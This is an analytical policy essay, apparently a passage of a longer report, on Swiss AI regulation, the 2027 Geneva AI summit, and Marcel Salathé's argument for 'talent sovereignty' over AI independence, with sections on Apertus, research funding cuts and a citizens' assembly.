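In its 2023 paper, economiesuisse rejected any law specific to AI, especially one on the EU's model. It argued that no legal definition of AI can be precise, so legislators would have to keep adjusting the law as the technology changed. It also thought existing law was nearly always adequate. OFCOM's later analysis found more gaps, but it compared Swiss law with the treaty and did not show that the gaps had caused harm.

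The federation economiesuisse welcomed the Council's decision on the day it was announced, in *Bonne nouvelle du Conseil fédéral* (2025). The German version, *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, warns that strict or detailed rules could slow innovation, citing the AI Act as the main example. It also asks for rules compatible with those of Switzerland's trading partners, above all the EU. These two requests are in tension, but a Swiss law could satisfy both by accepting compliance with the AI Act as sufficient without requiring it of everyone. The canton of Zurich wants to become a global centre for AI, and its economics director, Carmen Walker Späh, also defends the leanest possible regulation in Netzwoche's *Warum Zürich für eine möglichst schlanke KI-Regulierung kämpft* (2026).

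Salathé's recorded views are closest to those of this camp. He shares its complaint that the EU acted too soon, and like economiesuisse he wants investment in education and research. But he has not said whether Switzerland needs its own AI law, which is economiesuisse's main concern.

### The charge of lobbying

Angela Müller thinks Switzerland is moving too slowly. She runs the Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. The headline of *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, her June 2026 interview with Heimann, blames the delay on "intensive lobbying". Business has certainly lobbied, and economiesuisse publishes its demands, but it is harder to prove that this caused the delay. The Council explained the original timetable by saying that a bill of this size takes time and needs a study of its economic effects.

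Müller wants AI companies to meet conditions before their products reach the market, and those who use AI to meet conditions too. The AI Act imposes both kinds. She also calls for stronger public research, so that publicly funded AI can compete with products from the large technology companies. Salathé agrees with her about research funding. He argued in 2017 that society cannot hold privatised AI accountable, which is close to her worry about corporate power. He has no known position on her call for conditions before products reach the market.

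### The Geneva summit

The sharpest argument in Bern in 2026 was about international rules. Geneva will host the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, as Albert Rösti, the federal councillor responsible for communications, announced in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government has set aside nearly six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans. The government intends to present the Swiss approach there as a middle way, according to SATW's *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with OFCOM's deputy director.

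Rösti welcomes international governance of AI if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). He also wants to use the summit to promote Switzerland to AI companies. Hurni, a Social Democratic member of the upper chamber, answered in his column *IA* (2026) that minimal regulation means maximum danger.

Recent warnings from the AI industry helped the critics. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning publicly that people who build AI believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that on 2 October members of the lower chamber from every parliamentary group demanded that the summit focus on global risks. They wanted Switzerland to lead the work on minimum standards for the most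 capable models.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories made a similar demand in a motion. They asked the Council to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control the severe risks of very capable AI. The Council opposed the motion in November while sharing part of its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still adopt the motion, since the Council's opinion does not bind it. Even then, nothing would change for the CV software in Zurich, because the motion concerns a treaty on the most powerful models, not a Swiss law on everyday uses.

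Salathé does not share the fear behind these demands. "One day we will all die – but not because of AI," he told Bolzern (2026), in *Schweizer KI-Professor zerpflückt die Weltuntergangs-Panik*, adding that AI in healthcare would help people live longer. According to Atlantico's summary of his view in *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026), an interview from November, the real danger is that Europe will miss the AI revolution. His view conflicts with the premise of de Ventura's motion, but he has made no known comment on the motion itself or on what the summit should achieve. The interview also touches on regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. This does not show that he agrees with Müller, since companies can do this by asking for rules as well as by resisting them.

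Parliament is meanwhile preparing for the domestic bill. Nearly 30 of its 246 members have founded a cross-party group on AI under Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, who told Inside IT (*Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026) that members must understand the technology before they decide on its rules. The software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI support the group, so a company that the new law may regulate will back some of the legislators' education in AI.

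## Should Switzerland seek independence in AI or invest in talent?

Salathé thinks a country needs more than the freedom to write its own rules to be sovereign in AI, and that Switzerland lacks most of the other requirements too. He made this argument in two newsletter essays in 2025, *AI Sovereignty: The Emperor Has No Clothes* (about July) and *AI Sovereignty Is a Spectrum, Not a Switch* (about September). The months are estimates based on the essays' ages in Reletter's directory.

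### Salathé's case for talent

Salathé defines AI sovereignty as a country's ability to decide on the development and use of AI "without external constraints". He lists six requirements:

- substantial computing power under the country's direct control
- computing infrastructure that other countries cannot restrict
- large amounts of data
- many skilled engineers and researchers
- rules free from external pressure
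- energy that other countries cannot cut off

He thinks only the United States and possibly China meet all six. Switzerland meets one of them, talent. It makes no chips of its own, is too small and too careful about privacy to have much data, and depends on others for energy. He argues that money and political will would not be enough to change this, because building an advanced chip industry takes decades.

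The EU, with 450 million people, is large enough to seek independence in AI. Salathé finds its lack of decisive action "incredibly disappointing" and says local efforts are no substitute for a "go big or go home" approach.

Salathé thinks other countries should aim for "talent sovereignty", a strong national supply of people who can build on AI made anywhere. He expects most of the wealth from AI to come from applications in the long run, and these need people who understand both the technology and a field such as medicine. The same people can adapt foreign AI to local values and laws, and a country with enough of them will attract investment and partners from abroad. Salathé accepts that these countries would still depend on foreign AI. Most countries already rely on others for critical goods, and he thinks this has mostly made the world more stable and prosperous.

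In the first essay, Salathé praises the Swiss project to build a large language model as the kind of targeted effort that makes sense. He opens the sequel by saying that readers could easily mistake his argument for advice against investing in things like chips. In the sequel's title, he also presents sovereignty as a matter of degree, which he had not done in the first essay.

### A definition almost no country can meet

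The first essay's definition is so strict that even the United States may fail it. A Dutch company, ASML, alone makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's processors. Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the two superpowers. The United States is secure mainly because it can influence its suppliers. For example, American pressure has kept ASML from selling its best machines to China.

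Smaller countries may also have influence, which could make up for their lack of self-sufficiency. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) agrees with Salathé that sovereignty is overrated, but argues that national power increasingly comes from specialising and becoming indispensable to others. Talent alone does not give a country that kind of power, because a skilled engineer in Lausanne can take a job in California. The Netherlands matters to the chip industry because of the machines one Dutch company makes.

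*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026), a report from the American think tank Brookings, defines AI sovereignty as "a spectrum of strategies" for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. By that definition, a Swiss supercomputer or language model adds to sovereignty even if it runs on American chips. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls the stricter view the "N-2 problem" because it leaves every country except two dependent.

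The graded definition is more useful for Swiss policy because the government is not seeking full independence. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (November 2025) reports that the government is cautious even about smaller steps. The Federal Chancellery, which supports the Federal Council's work, doubts that sovereign AI is sustainable in the long term because it needs constant spending on equipment and staff. In his first essay, Salathé therefore argues against a goal that the government had not adopted. The practical question is how much partial independence is worth paying for, and the title of his sequel suggests that he would accept that framing.

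### What ETH Zurich and EPFL have built

Switzerland's attempt at partial independence comes mostly from its two federal institutes of technology. ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023, and more than ten academic institutions now support it. EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good* reports that the initiative has over 800 researchers and more than 20 million graphics processor (GPU) hours a year on Alps, a supercomputer at the national computing centre in Lugano, the equivalent of about 2,300 processors running day and night. The two institutes also set up the Swiss National AI Institute, which links their AI centres.

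The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a large language model. Its makers published the training data and code as well as the finished model, so that anyone can inspect, change and run it. The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes. According to a presentation by the computing centre, CSCS (2026), the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the text was not English. CSCS calls it comparable with Meta's Llama 3 models, first released in April 2024. So when Apertus appeared, it was well over a year behind other open models and further behind the best commercial ones.

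EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, who says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Version 1.5 handles images and audio as well as text. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, and a news site in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Anchisi's *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant, Lumo, in September 2026, which gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use.

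Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative have been cheap by international standards. Swissinfo puts the cost at about CHF 100 million for Alps and CHF 20 million for the Initiative through 2028, plus about CHF 10 million a year for management and energy. Singapore has set aside the equivalent of CHF 1.3 billion for AI projects. Salathé told Swissinfo that sovereignty would take "much bigger investments", though he called control of the whole supply chain "completely impossible" for a country of Switzerland's size. Alexander Ilic, who heads ETH Zurich's AI centre, expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times its present computing power within ten years. Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council and a dean at EPFL, says in ICTjournal's *L'infrastructure IA suisse est trop fragmentée* (2026) that the country's AI infrastructure is too fragmented.

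These projects make independence and talent harder to separate. Martin Jaggi, an EPFL professor who helps lead Apertus, calls the work a key factor in attracting and training top talent. People learn to build large models by building one, which requires a machine like Alps.

### When Washington restricted Anthropic's models

A reader who commented on Salathé's first essay complained of losing an hour with a customer to "hypotheticals" such as "what if the US pulls the plug tomorrow". On 12 June 2026 the American government did something close to that by using export controls to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models and restored them on 1 July.

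The reaction abroad was mainly about American power, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Foreign observers saw that Washington had a "kill switch", and the case for sovereignty grew stronger. The Center for Digital Trust at EPFL, Salathé's university, announced a November 2026 conference on Switzerland's options and described the country's dependence as "concrete and urgent". Salathé's two essays don't address the withdrawal because he wrote them months earlier.

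Skilled engineers could have helped a Swiss company that lost access by moving its software to another model, testing whether the results were still good enough and rewriting the parts that failed. They could not have rebuilt the missing model. A company without such engineers would have had to wait.

The easiest replacement is another American model, but the US government could restrict that one too. An open model is safer because nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded. Ticino's translation service did not depend on Anthropic. The Chancellery's spokesperson told Swissinfo that open-source models offer no extra stability, since a worldwide community maintains them voluntarily. That is a fair worry about updates, but the copy in use keeps working without them. Staff at Swiss public institutions maintain Apertus, so its future depends more on funding after 2028 than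 on volunteers.

The strongest open models are Chinese, and some countries are considering building on them. UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty* summarises a column about this by Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the university. But Chinese models have drawbacks. DeepSeek's, for instance, refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Running any open model also requires processors, which come from Nvidia. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 left Switzerland off the list of countries with unrestricted access to the best chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

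The harder objection to Salathé is that a fallback may not be good enough. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that in fields such as financial trading and legal work, a slightly better model can bring much larger rewards, so the second-best earns almost nothing. Salathé expects most of the wealth to come from applications, but if the best applications need the best models, a country with many talented developers could still lose its market in the weeks when only its competitors have access. The objection is weaker for work like translating cantonal documents, where an adequate result is enough.

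In *The Moonshot*, Leicht takes the objection further. He argues that if the most advanced AI is essential and the United States is unreliable, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own, "however high the costs". He has disputed both premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing. He calls any lesser plan for sovereignty "theatre".

Switzerland on its own could not act on Leicht's conclusion. Silicon Continent estimates that even a European effort would have to invest billions without earning anything along the way. Switzerland could join a shared project, such as the "Airbus for AI" that a group of researchers has proposed, modeled on the European aircraft maker. Salathé's remark about the EU going big or going home is compatible with this proposal, though he is not known to have endorsed it.

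A more affordable answer is to keep several suppliers and some capacity to run models domestically. *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, a guest column in The Korea Times, states the principle in its headline. For Switzerland this means paying for processors as well as people. Salathé ended his first essay by saying that control of computing infrastructure would not determine success in the AI age. The events of June make that hard to accept without qualification, but they support him on talent, because a company can do little with a backup model if nobody there can install it.

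### Public money, salaries and American scientists

Salathé blames Europe's shortage of talent on governments that spend too little on research and universities. He cites CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their papers at leading conferences. No EU university was in its top 20 for 2015 to 2025. He concedes that talent means more than conference papers. The ranking is also a poor measure of how many capable engineers a university trains, and a large department can publish more than a small one of equal quality.

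Salathé argues that the United States leads because public money came first and private money followed, and he cites Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s. The order of events there fits his claim, but one region during the Cold War is weak evidence for what would happen in Lausanne now. Switzerland also already has plenty of private research money. EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* puts Swiss research spending at 3.3% of GDP, among the five highest shares in the world, with two-thirds of it from the private sector. His complaint about low investment therefore fits much of Europe better than Switzerland, and he says himself that the Swiss have done "reasonably well".

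The same is true of pay. In 2025, when the Trump administration was cancelling thousands of research grants, the EU announced a €500 million programme to attract scientists. Salathé doubted that many Americans would come, because academic salaries in most of Europe are "way too low". Swissinfo's *Switzerland offers no lifeboat to US scientists* puts the average salary of a full professor at over $150,000 in the United States and well under €100,000 in most European countries. In Switzerland, a professor can earn more than CHF 200,000.

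Switzerland could compete on salary but chose not to start a programme of its own. Salathé thought the country was "missing out on some really good opportunities" and that the best people would probably come soon if it offered funding. ETH Zurich's president, Joël Mesot, objected on ethical grounds. When the EU shut Switzerland out of its research programme, Horizon Europe, other countries had used money to lure researchers away. Mesot did not want to do the same to American universities.

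The comparison is only partly convincing. In both cases one country gains from another's political troubles, but some of the American scientists had already lost their grants or been locked out of their laboratories. A job offer helps these scientists, and it is hard to see how it wrongs a university that can no longer pay for their work. Volker Thiel, a virologist in Bern, raised the more practical problem that Switzerland does not have enough positions for the researchers it already has.

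Even a generous programme might have done little for AI, because the cuts fell heavily on fields such as immunology and climate research, while AI remained a priority for the American government. Switzerland also recruits well without special offers. About two-thirds of ETH Zurich's professors and 70% of EPFL's come from abroad, and ETH Zurich reported more applications from the United States that spring.

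### The federal research cuts

In his essay, Salathé called the federal government's discussion of cutting more than CHF 460 million a year from education, research and innovation "deeply concerning and counterproductive". He later told Swissinfo that Switzerland was making cuts just when it should be using public money to attract private funding.

According to EPFL's *SNSF and Innosuisse Fundings Reduced by 5% Instead of Planned 10%* (2026), Parliament halved the planned cuts to the Swiss National Science Foundation, which pays for most competitive academic research, and to Innosuisse, the innovation agency. It rejected a proposal to drop the cuts altogether.

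| | Proposed cut | Adopted cut |
|---|---|---|
| Science Foundation, 2027 | CHF 131 million | CHF 65 million |
| Science Foundation, 2028 and 2029, each year | CHF 139 million | CHF 70 million |
| Innosuisse, 2027 | CHF 32 million | CHF 16 million |
| Innosuisse, 2028 and 2029, each year | CHF 33 million | CHF 16.5 million |

These two agencies account for only part of the original CHF 460 million. Parliament significantly reduced the whole savings package before finishing work on it in March 2026. The Science Foundation alone still loses CHF 205 million over three years, well above the roughly CHF 120 million that Swissinfo counted for Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative together. The foundation is keeping the limits on applications that it announced when it expected the larger cut.

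The government's reason for the cut was that research grants had grown disproportionately over 15 years, according to the finance department's (EFD) *Entlastungspaket 2027*. That growth makes a 5% cut look less drastic, though it does not show that the money was wasted. Economiesuisse has called for investment in research, but it welcomed the package in *EP27 adopted, need for action remains* (2026) and asked for defence to take priority. More savings may follow. In April the Federal Council planned to cut a further 1% from spending that is not fixed in advance by law, and to shift funds between Swiss research grants and EU programmes (economiesuisse, 2026). The lower chamber was still debating the federal budget in early December.

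### What the citizens' assembly asked for

Long-term research funding also has support outside the universities, though the evidence comes from a citizens' assembly that Salathé's centre organised. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. From the 177 people who were willing and available, they drew 40 by weighted lottery to balance age, sex, education and political views. An outside association, Demoscan, designed and ran the discussions.

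The assembly's 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, secure funding for research, help for people whose jobs change, labels for work made by humans, and legislation on data protection and cybercrime.

The survey fits poorly with some of Salathé's opinions. He finds the EU's privacy law too burdensome, but 68% of respondents chose data protection as a priority for Swiss AI policy, and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and he has dismissed the most extreme form of this fear. Only 28% were excited about improving Switzerland's competitiveness. These results do not show support for the AI Act, since people can want strict rules and still object to vague ones.

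The survey had a response rate of about 10%, so it probably overrepresents people already interested in the subject. It found that 57% trust universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, but this result needs particular care because a university asked the question. Salathé did not distance himself from the results. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, he says that citizens must be able to help shape the technology, and he hopes to extend the process to the whole country.

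### What EPFL stands to gain

EPFL would gain from the university funding that Salathé recommends, but it also gains when Switzerland pursues independence, because it helps to build Apertus. Its AI Center, which Salathé co-directs, presents the model as a step towards "a sovereign AI infrastructure", a goal that sounds much like the one he called a pipe dream. Self-interest therefore does not explain why he prefers talent to sovereignty.

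Chatham House and the World Economic Forum, neither of which depends on Swiss research funding, reach much the same conclusion as Salathé against full independence. The case for investing in talent is also strong, because every option, from adapting foreign models to building a Swiss one, needs skilled people.

Salathé's professional interest as an EPFL professor matters more when he turns from talent in general to university budgets. Most young people in Switzerland train through apprenticeships, and many of those who will use AI in a workshop or an insurance office will never study at EPFL. The federal government spends about CHF 4.8 billion a year on higher education and CHF 1.1 billion on vocational training. Salathé has made no known proposal for how to divide new money between the two.
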